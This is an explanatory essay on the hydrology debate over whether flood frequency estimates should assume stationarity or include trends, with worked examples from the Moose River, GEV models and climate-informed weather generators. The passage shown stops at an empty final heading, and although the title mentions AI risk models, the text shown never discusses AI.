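# The "stationarity is immortal" argument against trend models of floods, and whether it applies to AI risk models

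## How rare floods are estimated, and what stationarity means

Most of the flood estimates that engineers use to size dams, bridges, levees and drains rely on stationarity, the assumption that the probabilities of floods on a river do not depend on the date. If a flow had a 1% chance of occurring in 1960, it has a 1% chance of occurring this year. In 2008 a group of hydrologists declared that climate change had made this assumption untenable. The hydrologists Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari, along with several others, answered that hydrology cannot do without it, and that the usual alternative, a model with a trend in it, can easily make worse predictions. The two sides disagree partly about definitions and partly about how much can be inferred from a few decades of measurements.

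### From a gauge record to a 100-year flood

Engineers usually start with a series of annual maxima, the largest flow at a gauge in each year. From these they estimate the 100-year flood, the flow that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The name misleads people into thinking that such a flood is a century away. England, Cohn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, the US federal manual better known as Bulletin 17C, that the risk accumulates. If p is the chance in one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over a century. The return period T, the average wait for the flood, equals 1/p as long as p stays the same from year to year.

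Forty years of data are too few to measure a once-in-a-hundred-years flood directly. So the engineer picks a family of probability distributions with a few adjustable parameters, fits it to the annual maxima, and reads off the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, which statisticians call a quantile. There are no data beyond the largest flood on record, so estimates in that range depend on the shape of the chosen curve.

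One common choice is the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV. White, Blanton and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis*, use it for annual maximum sea levels along the US coast, where the problem has the same form as on a river. The probability that a year's maximum stays at or below y is

F(y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

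The location μ sets where the distribution sits, the scale σ sets how widely it spreads, and the shape ξ governs the upper tail: the larger ξ is, the less surprising a monstrous flood becomes. Setting F equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for y gives the T-year level:

r(T) = μ + (σ/ξ) · { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

The shape parameter matters most for the rare events in question, but it was very uncertain at any single site because the tide gauges that White and colleagues studied had only 34 to 43 usable annual maxima each.

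US federal agencies have instead used the log-Pearson Type III distribution since 1967. In the simple case the analyst takes base-10 logarithms of the annual maxima and computes their mean m, their standard deviation s and their skewness, a measure of lopsidedness. The flood Q with a chosen exceedance probability then follows from

log₁₀ Q = m + K·s

where K depends only on the skewness and the probability.

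England and colleagues work through an example from the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, which drains about 75 square miles of forest. The 68 annual peaks from 1947 to 2014 range from 1,160 to 4,940 cubic feet per second, with the largest in 1973. Their logarithms have a mean of 3.3286, a standard deviation of 0.1403 and a skewness of about 0.4, for which K at the 1% level is about 2.613. So log₁₀ Q = 3.3286 + 2.613 × 0.1403 = 3.6952, and the 100-year flood is 4,957 cubic feet per second (about 140 cubic metres per second), slightly above the 1973 peak. The same curve gives a 500-year flood of 6,313 cubic feet per second, 28% above that peak.

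The 95% confidence limits on the Moose River's 100-year flood are 4,131 and 7,735. The river passed the lower limit four times in 68 years, while its largest flood in that period was less than two thirds of the upper limit. The range is this wide even with a fairly long record, no missing years, and the assumption that nothing about the river's floods changed between 1947 and 2014.

### What it means for a model to be stationary

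A stochastic process is a mathematical model that assigns a random variable to each moment in time; for annual maxima, one random variable to each year. The 68 peaks on the Moose River are then a single draw from each of 68 random variables. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, a paper of 2014, trace the idea of stationarity to two Russian mathematicians. Andrey Kolmogorov used the word in 1931 for a probability density that does not change in time, Aleksandr Khinchin gave the formal definition in 1934, and Kolmogorov restated it concisely in 1938. In symbols, close to those of Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, a process x(t) is stationary if and only if

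F(x(t₁), x(t₂), …, x(tₙ)) = F(x(t₁ + τ), x(t₂ + τ), …, x(tₙ + τ))

for every n, every choice of times t₁ to tₙ and every shift τ, where F is now the joint probability distribution of the values in brackets.

With n = 1, this means that every year has the same distribution, so the chance of exceeding 4,957 cubic feet per second is the same in 1950 as in 2050. With n = 2, the relation between two years can depend on how far apart they are but not on the date. Larger values of n apply the same requirement to larger sets of years.

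A stationary process can produce a record that varies widely from year to year, just as repeated throws of a die give different numbers. The years also need not be independent, so high values can cluster for decades. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari illustrate this with an artificial series of 1,000 values generated by a stationary process. The first 150 values include a large jump upward at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120, and an analyst who had only those values might well divide them into three regimes with three different means.

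In a nonstationary process, at least one statistical property, such as the mean, is a function of time. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari split a process into two parts, x(t) = d(t) + v(t), where v is stationary. If d is a constant, x is stationary. If d is a fixed function of time, such as a rising straight line (a deterministic trend), the mean of x changes over time and x is nonstationary. If d is itself a stationary random process, x is stationary too, even though its local average drifts up and down and, as they remark, "many would regard it as nonstationary". Much of the dispute is about whether to model a rise in a flood record as a deterministic trend or as random drift.

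Stationarity is therefore a property of a model, and strictly speaking a river is neither stationary nor nonstationary. England and colleagues make the same point about data in Bulletin 17C. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, used the term more loosely, for natural systems that fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, adopted the formal definition, a joint distribution that does not vary over time, so the two camps now at least define the word the same way.

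### Adding a trend or a covariate

The second half of the Moose River record averages about 2,380 cubic feet per second and the first half about 2,120, a rise of 12%. This could easily be luck. If nothing had changed and the years were independent, a gap at least that wide (in either direction) would still turn up nearly one time in five. An analyst who takes the rise seriously anyway can put it into the GEV by making the location a straight line in time:

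μ(t) = a + bt

The scale and shape usually stay constant. White and colleagues did this for their tide gauges, counting t from 2000, because 19 of the 29 gauges showed statistically significant upward trends. The median slope was 4.6 millimetres a year, or about 0.2 metres over the 43-year study period, compared with 100-year sea levels of 1 to 4 metres.

When only the location parameter changes, every quantile shifts by the same amount. On the Moose River, a line through the averages of the two halves of the record rises about 7.6 cubic feet per second each year. Extending that line from 2014 to 2050 would add roughly 270 cubic feet per second to the 100-year flood. Even without a trend, the confidence limits on that flood were already 3,600 cubic feet per second apart.

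A 100-year flood now needs a date attached (White and colleagues give theirs for the conditions of 2000), and the return period is no longer simply 1/p. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, define it as the expected wait from a stated starting year. Counting years from that start, and writing pₓ for the chance of the flood in year x,

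T = Σ x · pₓ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₓ₋₁), summed over x = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term in the sum is a wait of x years multiplied by the probability that the first flood comes in year x, so the sum is the average wait. If p is always 0.01, the average wait is 100 years. If p starts at 0.01 and is multiplied by 1.02 each year, the average wait is about 47 years.

Time is a crude explanation for change, so many modellers prefer a covariate, a measured quantity other than time, such as the share of a river basin covered by towns. If φ(t) is the value of that quantity in year t, the location parameter becomes a + bφ(t). This ties the change to a possible cause, but an estimate for 2050 then requires a value of φ for 2050. The most general model in *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) lets all three GEV parameters depend on a covariate, with two constants for each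 parameter.

| Version of the GEV | What varies | Constants to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | nothing | 3 |
| Trend in location | μ = a + bt | 4 |
| Covariate in location | μ = a + bφ(t) | 4 |
| Covariate in location and scale | μ and σ | 5 |
| Covariate in all three parameters | μ, σ and ξ | 6 |

The log-Pearson Type III distribution also has three parameters, and a straight line in its mean makes four.

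American practice currently includes both stationary and nonstationary models. England and colleagues assumed time invariance throughout Bulletin 17C, but they tell analysts to use time-varying parameters or other suitable techniques where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify climate's effect on flood risk. NOAA (2025), the US weather and ocean agency, announced that Atlas 15, its next national set of rainfall frequency estimates, would use a nonstationary method.

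### What one more parameter can do

Going from three constants to four may make flood estimates less reliable. To see why, imagine many records of the same length from the same river, and an estimate of the 100-year flood from each. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. An engineer with a single record gets only one of these estimates, and if the variance is high, it can be far from the true value even when the method has no bias.

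If floods on the river are growing, a stationary model is biased because it mixes today's conditions with those of sixty years ago. A correct trend removes that bias, but its slope has to be estimated from the same few dozen observations as the other parameters, which increases the variance. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis therefore treat the choice as an ordinary model selection problem, in which the question is whether the reduction in bias is worth the extra variance. In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues agree that the added parameters raise the variance, but they don't agree that this is a reason to leave climate change out.

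A model overfits when the extra parameters follow accidents of one record. It then matches old data better but predicts new data worse, so a close fit to the past is poor evidence for a trend. An out-of-sample test guards against this by comparing predictions with data not used in the fitting. White and colleagues tested their predictions across space by leaving out one site at a time and predicting its 100-year sea level from the rest. For a trend in floods, it is more informative to test across time, by fitting the model to the early years and judging it on the later ones.

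### The exchange from 2008 to 2015

Milly and colleagues declared that "Stationarity is dead" in *Science* on 1 February 2008. When Koutsoyiannis and Montanari searched Google Scholar in March 2014, they found 1,350 papers containing that phrase and none containing "Stationarity is not dead".

Criticism had begun in 2011 with two papers in the *Journal of the American Water Resources Association*. Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn, who was later one of the main contributors to Bulletin 17C, wrote "Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?", and Koutsoyiannis wrote about slow natural fluctuations that can be mistaken for trends. In "Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity", Matalas (2012) questioned whether stationarity was dead or merely had a secondary status. In 2014 Koutsoyiannis and Montanari published their paper on the misuse of the term, and then Montanari and Koutsoyiannis published the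 one subtitled "Stationarity is Immortal!". Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby followed in 2015 with "Stationarity is undead".

The seven people who wrote the 2008 article, joined by two new colleagues, published the reply in September 2015. They stood by the declaration but conceded that nobody had yet found the "suitable successor" to stationarity that they had called for in 2008.

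## The case that stationarity is dead

In 2008, Milly and six co-authors made a narrower claim than their title suggests. They wrote that stationarity "should no longer serve as a central, default assumption" in assessing and planning for water risks. They knew that it had never been exactly true. Dams and growing towns alter rivers, and slow swings in the oceans shift rainfall from one decade to the next. But planners knew how to adjust for dams and towns, and they had generally assumed that the natural swings were small enough to ignore. Milly and his co-authors thought human-caused warming was too large and too widespread to adjust for or ignore.

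*Non-stationarity of the validity of stationarity* (Milly, 2011) describes the assumption as an approximation that works if the record is long enough to capture a river's variability and the planning horizon is short enough for that variability to continue. Milly acknowledged that bridges and dams whose designers relied on it still stand because the designs could tolerate some error, but warming may make that error larger.

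### The physical argument

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. Where winds bring moist air together, the extra vapour means more rain and possibly larger floods. Warming also shrinks the snowpacks and glaciers that store winter precipitation for the summer, so a river's seasonal flow can change even if its yearly total does not. The dry belts on either side of the tropics also appear to be spreading towards the poles. Milly and his colleagues added that stationarity "cannot be revived", because warming would very likely continue even if countries cut emissions sharply, as carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans respond slowly.

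Little of this was new in 2008, and the seven conceded that hydrologists had kept assuming stationarity for sensible reasons, since river flows had not clearly left their natural range and few people trusted climate projections. In their view, the main change was that climate models, when given the history of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate, had reproduced the global pattern of twentieth-century trends in annual streamflow with some skill. GFDL's *Runoff in a Changing Climate*, a web page from the US climate-modelling laboratory where Milly was based, describes projections from 12 such models for the middle of this century. They generally agree on more runoff at high northern latitudes and less in southwestern North America, the Mediterranean and southern Africa.

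This evidence is about how much water a river carries in a year. Changes in floods are harder to establish. The 2008 article called attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency "equivocal". According to GFDL, local flood risk depends on storm dynamics and on how a river basin responds, and global models represent both poorly. Robert Hirsch, who co-wrote the 2008 article, was more cautious in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011). He found very mixed trends in the size of annual floods, with some clusters of rising trends and a strong cluster of falling ones, and warned that many other sources of nonstationarity may be much larger than climate change. So the 2008 case was considerably stronger for water supply than for the 100-year flood.

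### A stationary part inside a nonstationary whole

In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues put the claim into an equation:

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t)·z(t)

Z is the quantity planners care about, such as the annual flow. The functions a and b are deterministic, and human influence on the climate might set them. The random part, z, might stand for the chaotic weather that would occur anyway. If z is stationary but a or b changes with time, Z is nonstationary.

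The 100-year flood follows directly. Z exceeds a flow y exactly when z exceeds (y − a)/b (for positive b), so if z has a 1% chance of exceeding some value q, then

100-year flood in year t = a(t) + b(t)·q

A rise in a works like a trend in the GEV's location, while a rise in b spreads the floods out and affects the rare ones most. The log-Pearson formula in Bulletin 17C, log₁₀ Q = m + K·s, already has this form, with constants m and s in place of a and b. If s grew by 10% on the Moose River and m stayed the same, the 100-year flood would rise 9%, from 4,957 to about 5,390 cubic feet per second. The typical flood would barely change, so an analyst who looked only for a trend in the average would miss the rise.

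Milly and colleagues also use the equation to answer one of their critics. In *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, Matalas had concluded that stationarity is almost always part of a time series and "remains alive and well". Milly and colleagues agree that it is a useful assumption about z, but say they had declared it dead for Z, and regard the rest as semantics. They seem right, since a bridge has to withstand Z. Estimating a and b is the harder problem.

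### Why warming is unlike a dam

Hydrologists have long used nonstationary models. When a city spreads over a river basin, they can estimate the effect on floods from information about that basin and methods other hydrologists developed elsewhere. They can then check the methods by "hindcasting", or running them on past years and comparing the results with what the river did. They can also test the methods on other basins with new suburbs.

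Warming allows much less of this. A modeller has to represent the whole globe, even to answer a question about one small river, and there are no other globes to compare it with. The warming is also too slow, and its signal so far too weak, for people to see its full effects before they have to decide what to build. The distant past doesn't help much either, because the geological record, according to Milly and colleagues, contains no rise in greenhouse gases as rapid as this one.

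"Stationarity Is Dead" extends its claim to all rivers, even remote ones that nobody has dammed or built beside, because of the scale and uniqueness of climate change. But that uniqueness also makes any replacement for stationarity hard to test. A formula for urban runoff has a track record over many basins, whereas a projection of floods in 2070 has none, and hydrologists can test only parts of it against the past century. Critics could accept the paper's whole argument and still prefer the simpler, stationary model.

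### Trends that a test would miss

If warming is changing floods, one might expect to see it in the records. Milly and colleagues reply that the signal may be real and growing and still be impossible to distinguish, for now, from natural variability. They are worried about type II errors, in which a test fails to find a trend that exists. (A type I error is finding a trend that doesn't exist.)

Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Brief Communication*, link the two errors to what a society then does. After a type I error it wastes money on defences that it doesn't need, and after a type II error it suffers floods for which it has not prepared. Analysts usually fix the chance of a type I error at 5% and never calculate the other one. For a straight-line trend, the chance of a type II error is

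β = P[ T ≤ t* − √n · ρ/√(1 − ρ²) ]

where n is the number of years, ρ is the correlation between the floods and the year, t* is the threshold for statistical significance, and T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A long record or a strong correlation makes β small.

The Moose River gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that the 12% rise between the two halves of its record is real, that it is steady, and that the scatter of the logarithms around it matches the scatter in the record. Then ρ is about 0.2 over the full 68 years, and lower in a shorter record because the trend has had less time to build up. With independent years and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the formula gives these chances of missing the trend:

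| Years of record | Chance of missing the trend |
|---|---|
| 40 | 82% |
| 68 | 49% |
| 100 | 9% |

With the actual 68 years of data, the test would detect the trend only about half the time. At the 1% significance level, it would miss the trend three times in four.

Missing this growth would matter because engineers build dams and bridges to last for decades. If floods kept growing at this rate, they would be about 18% larger after 50 years. A flood that had a 1% chance at the start would have a nearly 3% chance at the end.

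This is a good argument against treating "not significant" as "no trend", but it isn't evidence of a trend. The calculation assumes one, and a similar calculation would show that the same test easily misses a decline. Milly and colleagues therefore need a reason from outside the record to expect change, and they use thermodynamics to argue that the water cycle has to change if the planet is warming. That is persuasive for the water cycle as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether floods on a particular river will grow or shrink. The type II argument is strongest where physics at least gives the direction of change, as with very heavy rain in many places.

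Vogel and colleagues point out that only a longer record or a better explanation of the trend can reduce both errors at once. They also consider reversing the usual test, so that the analyst assumes a trend until the data contradict it. Forty years of data would hardly ever contradict it, so the starting assumption would decide the result, as it does now.

### What the 2015 reply concedes

Milly and colleagues concede a good deal. They accept that extra parameters increase the variance of an estimate, and that climate models disagree widely, share biases and have not been tested enough for hydrology. They treat each projection as a sample from the possible futures that depends on an assumed path of emissions. They also share the fear that engineers who drop proven methods for speculative ones could build far too much, or build something that fails catastrophically.

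They propose a model with a stationary component, for the river without human-caused warming, and a climate component, made up of a projection and a random error around it. The estimate of the climate component would draw on theory, models, data and expert opinion. They say they never suggested that the historical record alone could identify the parameters of a nonstationary model, so extending a straight line fitted to the Moose River's floods is not a fair example of what they want. They also deny proposing to design from climate projections alone, which they call "a far-fetched idea".

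Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had objected that such projections reduce bias only if they are reliable. Milly and colleagues answer that reliability is a matter of degree and that even models of urbanization are imperfect. They argue that a poor model of a process is no reason to leave the process out of a plan. This seems correct but incomplete. A planner can use an unreliable projection to look for weak points, for example by asking whether a spillway would survive a flood 30% larger than any on record, without giving that flood a probability. But the planner needs a probability to revise the estimate of the 100-year flood, and then the quality of the projection matters a great deal.

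### Did the critics admit nonstationarity?

In their reply, Milly and colleagues also argue that their critics had implicitly accepted nonstationarity. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, had argued that a simple model with familiar flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose match to reality is uncertain. Yet they suggested that one might want to recognize "the increased uncertainty" that human influence on the climate could introduce. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had recommended "stationarity (and larger uncertainty)" where nobody can make credible predictions. Milly and colleagues take both remarks to imply that the variance will be larger in the future than it was in the past, and a process whose variance changes over time is nonstationary by definition.

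The charge fails against Koutsoyiannis and Montanari because they were comparing two models of the same river, not the future with the past. A stationary model treats all of the variation as random, whereas a nonstationary model attributes part of it to a known function of time. The stationary model's uncertainty is therefore larger, and it is the same size every year.

Forecasts from a stationary model can also be less certain for years further ahead. Suppose each year's departure from the average is half the previous year's departure plus a random shock. Once this year's flow is known, the variance of the forecast is 75% of the long-run variance for next year, 94% for the year after, and close to 100% from then on. The uncertainty grows because this year's flow is less useful for predicting later years, while the model stays the same.

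Lins and Cohn are more vulnerable to this argument. If they would add uncertainty to the coming decades because of human influence on the climate, but would not add it to the 1920s, then the distribution they assign to a year depends on which year it is. That makes their model mildly nonstationary, even with no trend in the mean. In the same year, Milly recommended an "increasing allowance for the growing uncertainties in climate", which is nearly the same advice and might well lead an engineer to build the same, somewhat higher wall.

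### A candidate successor: the climate-informed weather generator

Milly and colleagues wanted a method that combined physics with statistics. Sergiy Vorogushyn, a hydrologist at the GFZ Helmholtz Centre for Geosciences in Potsdam, described one in April 2026 in *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate*, a blog post for the European Geosciences Union (EGU). A climate model typically supplies one 30-year run for a given future period. The model's grid is too coarse to represent local storms, and 30 simulated years are too few to estimate a 100-year flood, just as 30 years of gauge records are. Vorogushyn proposes using a weather generator, a statistical model that produces artificial daily weather for as many years as the user wants.

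Nguyen, Vorogushyn and colleagues (2024), in *A non-stationary climate-informed weather generator for assessing future flood risks*, built one for Germany and its surroundings. They began by sorting every day from 1950 to 2021 into one of six circulation patterns, according to the map of air pressure over Europe, and into a summer or winter half-year. For each of these 12 classes they fitted a distribution of daily rainfall at each of 540 grid cells. The scale of the distribution depends on that day's average temperature across the region, T:

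σ = exp(σ₀ + σ₁T)

If σ₁ is positive, warmer days bring heavier rain for the same circulation pattern. The model has one more parameter than a stationary version, and in about 70% of the fits it scored better on a criterion that penalizes complexity.

To simulate the future, Nguyen and colleagues took daily pressure and temperature from nine climate models, which simulate both better than they simulate rainfall. The pressure maps determine the sequence of circulation patterns, and the temperatures adjust the rainfall distributions. The generator then draws artificial weather that preserves the correlations in rainfall between places and between days. Under a moderate emissions pathway, extreme daily rainfall mostly rose by up to 20% for 2031–2060 and up to 40% for 2071–2100. In the method's last step, hydrologists run thousands of years of such weather through a model of the river and estimate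 the 100-year flood from the simulated flows.

This partly avoids the problem of fitting a trend to a few dozen annual maxima. The region warmed by about 1.9 °C over the 72 years, but its daily temperature has a standard deviation of 7.3 °C, so σ₁ mostly reflects the difference between warm and cold days, of which there are thousands. But the method assumes that rain on today's warm days is a good guide to rain in a warmer climate.

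The July 2021 flood on the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, illustrates what the long simulations can add. Nguyen, Merz and Vorogushyn (2025), in *A Climate-Informed Regional Weather Generator for Exploring Hydrological Extremes*, compared three estimates of its return period. A conventional analysis of the previous 75 years of measurements gave about 4 billion years, nearly the age of the Earth. Adding five reconstructed historical floods reduced this to about 8,000 years, and 12,000 years of simulated weather and river flow gave about 5,000. The last two figures are at least believable and roughly agree, although a 5,000-year flood should occur only two or three times in 12,000 years. The comparison tests the effect of having more information, but provides little evidence of whether the generator gets climate change right.

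Nguyen and colleagues checked the generator mainly against the same 1950–2021 weather used to fit it. It reproduced heavy daily rain well at 85% of locations, but it underestimated how closely rainfall at one place follows the previous day's rainfall at another. As a result, it slightly underestimated extreme rainfall over whole river basins, particularly in summer. They also assume that the six circulation patterns will keep their shapes and change only in how often they occur and how long they last. Their method is a candidate to replace stationarity, but it still treats the climate within each 30-year period as stationary. Vorogushyn writes in the EGU post that the robustness of the approach "needs further thorough evaluation".

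## The case that stationarity is immortal

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis call stationarity immortal because, in their view, anyone who predicts the future from data has to hold something constant. They would say that the designers of the German weather generator had to treat each 30-year period as stationary.

They also object to the word "dead". In *A Comment on Stationarity and Nonstationarity*, Koutsoyiannis (2012) compared killing an abstract concept to killing a ghost. He argued that it would require proving the concept's definition inconsistent, which Milly and his co-authors had not tried to do. Without the dramatic wording, Koutsoyiannis wrote, their message was just "things change", which Heraclitus had said about 2,500 years earlier. The two 2014 papers turn this complaint about language into an argument about what engineers should do.

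### The argument in five steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Stationarity and nonstationarity are properties of models, not of rivers.
2. In a nonstationary model, at least one statistic, such as the mean, is a deterministic function of time.
3. Fitting a curve to the record is not enough to establish that function. The modeller has to deduce it from something other than the record, and then check it against data that played no part in building the model.
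4. Even a good function leaves some variation unexplained, and the modeller has to treat this residual as stationary.
5. If nobody can predict the change, nobody can write down the function. The modeller should then use a stationary model and accept its wider uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer accepts all five steps and sees a rise in a flood record, with no independent explanation for it. The engineer will treat the rise as one of the river's slow swings and allow for more of them, rather than extend the rise into the future.

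### One river, one history

Stationarity is defined by probabilities, so it concerns all the histories a river might have had. The average flow in 1990 across all those histories is the ensemble mean for 1990. The average over several decades of the one real history is a temporal mean. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari stress that gauges provide only temporal means. These rise and fall by chance even when the ensemble mean is constant, so a high average since 1990 does not show that the ensemble mean has risen.

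Many hydrologists still talk as if rivers themselves were nonstationary. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026), for example, attributes "pronounced temporal non-stationarity" to hydrological systems because of seasons, climate and changes in land use. One can make the same claim just as strongly by saying that a model with constant statistics will describe these systems badly. The argument's first step therefore clarifies the language without favouring either side.

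### A mean that changes at random

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis support the second step with a small example. Suppose that a river's annual floods are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 800 cubic metres per second around their mean. Now suppose that the mean is random too, and takes a new value every year with a standard deviation of 600. It is tempting to call this process nonstationary because its mean keeps changing. But the two sources of randomness simply add up:

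standard deviation = √(800² + 600²) = 1,000

Every year has the same distribution, with the same overall mean and a standard deviation of 1,000, so the process is stationary. The changes in the mean now count as extra scatter around the overall mean. A statistic, in the mathematical sense used here, is an average over everything that might happen, including every value the changing mean might take, so it cannot itself be random.

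This is correct, and it corrects a common mistake. But Montanari and Koutsoyiannis infer more from the word "deterministic" than the example supports. In mathematics, a deterministic function is one that isn't random. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari explain it as "precisely known and perfectly predictable", which is a much stronger condition. In the trend model μ(t) = a + bt, the constants a and b are fixed but unknown, and the analyst estimates them with some error. The same is true of the mean in a stationary model. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis themselves describe the statistics of a process as "typically unknown constants".

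A nonstationary model can have an unknown slope, just as a stationary model can have an unknown mean, because the definition doesn't require anyone to know the function exactly. Showing that a fitted slope deserves less trust than a fitted mean requires the third step of the argument.

### Deduction and unused data

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari say that to claim nonstationarity, a modeller must establish the function of time by deductive reasoning and validate it with data not used to build the model. In *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty* (2011), Koutsoyiannis also requires that the function apply to the future.

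Their argument rests mainly on the artificial series of 1,000 values, whose first 150 seem to fall into three regimes. To generate it, a computer draws a level at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It keeps that level for a random number of steps, 50 on average, and then draws another. At every step it also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The series stays near 1.8 for the first 70 steps and then jumps to about 3.5. The process is stationary despite such jumps because the rule that generates the series never changes.

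An analyst who fits a separate mean to each past regime leaves only the variance of the noise unexplained, 0.2² = 0.04. But the analyst doesn't know when the next jump will come or where it will lead, so over a long future those means explain none of the variation in the levels. Koutsoyiannis puts the unexplained variance at 0.38, almost ten times as large, so an engineer who designed for 0.04 would be badly overconfident. (The rule itself implies 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, so a factor of about seven is more typical.)

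The example shows that a stationary process can produce a record like this one, but not that such records usually come from stationary processes. The jump is also unusually large. A level of 3.5 is three standard deviations above the average. A level that high comes up about once in 740 draws, and a series of 1,000 steps contains only about 20 draws.

For a fairer comparison, Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, used two artificial 100-year river records. They made one from independent random values with an added step change, and took the other from a longer stationary series in which high and low values cluster. They then applied a standard test for abrupt changes, along with versions that allow for dependence between years. All of the tests pointed to a change around 1974–1975 in both records, although only the first contained a real one. This is a good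 reason not to infer either nonstationarity or stationarity from a record alone.

Information from outside the record can show whether a river has changed. Serinaldi and colleagues give the example of a dam. An engineer who knows about the dam doesn't need a trend test to detect a change, and can go straight to measuring how much the river has changed. Without that knowledge, the engineer learns from the test only that something other than pure chance may be at work, and can't say whether the effect will last.

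Taken literally, though, the demand for deduction would rule out nearly everything in hydrology. Hydrologists know how much paving raises flood peaks largely because they have measured it. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis themselves say in a postscript to their 2014 paper that models of complex hydrological systems are "necessarily inductive", because modellers have to fit them to data.

Serinaldi and colleagues offer a more workable version, in which reasoning establishes that a change exists and data establish its size. In their example, the Earth's orbit explains the yearly cycle of the seasons, but only measurements on a particular river can show how strong the cycle is there. This version can also apply to climate change, because the physics of water vapour gives a reason to expect heavier rain, and measurements could in principle show how much heavier. The case for a trend in floods is weaker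 on the other condition, which is that the model be validated with data not used to build it.

That condition is the more useful of the two, and there is no reason to apply it only to nonstationary models. A stationary model fitted to the floods of 1950–1985 also makes a prediction about 1986–2020 that can be wrong. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari say that any model should be consistent with the data, but they require this extra proof only from a model with a trend. In effect, they make stationarity the default. That choice doesn't follow from the definition, though one can defend it on grounds of simplicity.

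### The changes they accept

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept nonstationary models in some cases. If hydrologists know how the share of urban land in a river basin grew, the two think a nonstationary model can use this to explain past floods. Without such figures, they would treat the basin's characteristics as random and accept a stationary model with more uncertainty. They also accept nonstationary models of the future when people plan and control the change, as with a new reservoir or a scheme to take water from the river.

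A covariate doesn't necessarily make a model nonstationary. Serinaldi and colleagues point out that many flood models depend on climate indices, such as those that track El Niño, which fluctuate at random. If the index is stationary, so is the flood model, and they call such models "doubly stochastic". Floods have a different distribution in El Niño years, but nobody can say decades ahead which years those will be. A model that depends on urban area, however, is nonstationary if that area grows along a known path.

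Even where conditions clearly changed in the past, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari usually prefer a stationary model of the future. They recommend "stationarizing" the old data, which means adjusting them to the conditions the engineer expects from now on. If a dam opened in 1980, for instance, the engineer would work out what the flows before 1980 would have been with the dam in place. The whole record then describes the river as it is now, so the engineer can analyse it in the usual way.

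The equation that Milly and colleagues used in their reply, Z(t) = a(t) + b(t)·z(t), shows what this involves. To convert a flood from year t to the conditions of year T, the hydrologist removes the old a and b and puts in the new ones:

adjusted flood = a(T) + b(T) · [Z(t) − a(t)] / b(t)

Suppose annual floods on a small river averaged 100 cubic metres per second in 1970, with a standard deviation of 20, and urban growth has since raised these figures to 130 and 26. A flood of 120 in 1970 was one standard deviation above average, so the equivalent flood today is 130 + 26 = 156.

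So stationarizing requires the same two functions as a nonstationary model of the past, and any error in them carries over into the adjusted record. It does avoid the risk of extending the functions beyond the present. Stationarizing is sensible for a town that has run out of land to build on, but if the town is still growing, a flood estimate for today's conditions will soon be too low.

Koutsoyiannis doesn't count climate change among the acceptable cases. The 2011 paper allows nonstationary models of climate in principle, where someone has established what drives the change, but it rejects basing them on current climate models, which fail to reproduce even the past. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2014), in *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, are a little more open. They say recent projections of rainfall and river flow have not come true so far, but they would use such predictions "whenever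 these prove to be reliable".

Koutsoyiannis also disputes mainstream climate findings. *A cool look at hydroclimatic risk* (Koutsoyiannis and Iliopoulou, 2025) calls the climate crisis "a political doctrine" and says that observations have falsified the expected increase in atmospheric water vapour. The statistical argument doesn't depend on these claims. A short record is hard to interpret whether or not the planet is warming, and the definitions are the same either way. But someone who accepts the mainstream physics has a reason to expect change that Koutsoyiannis doesn't recognize, and is therefore closer to meeting the first of the two conditions.

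### What the residual proves

The fourth step gives the argument its name. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis write that it isn't paradoxical to call stationarity immortal, "as immortal is the need for statistical descriptions". No model will ever explain every flood, and a modeller who wants to say anything about the unexplained part has to assume that some of its properties persist.

In *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, Matalas reached much the same conclusion from the general theory of time series. He added that the stationary part sometimes appears only after differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one.

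Montanari and Koutsoyiannis go slightly too far in calling the remainder "necessarily stationary". If the spread b(t) is growing, subtracting the mean a(t) leaves b(t)·z(t), whose variance is still growing. The analyst must also model the change in spread to leave a stationary remainder. Elsewhere in the paper, they do require that the model describe the change well.

This is a minor quibble, and Milly and colleagues accept the general point. But a stationary z doesn't help anyone choose a model, because z can be stationary whether the 100-year flood stays the same for a century or doubles.

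### Does nonstationarity forbid learning from data?

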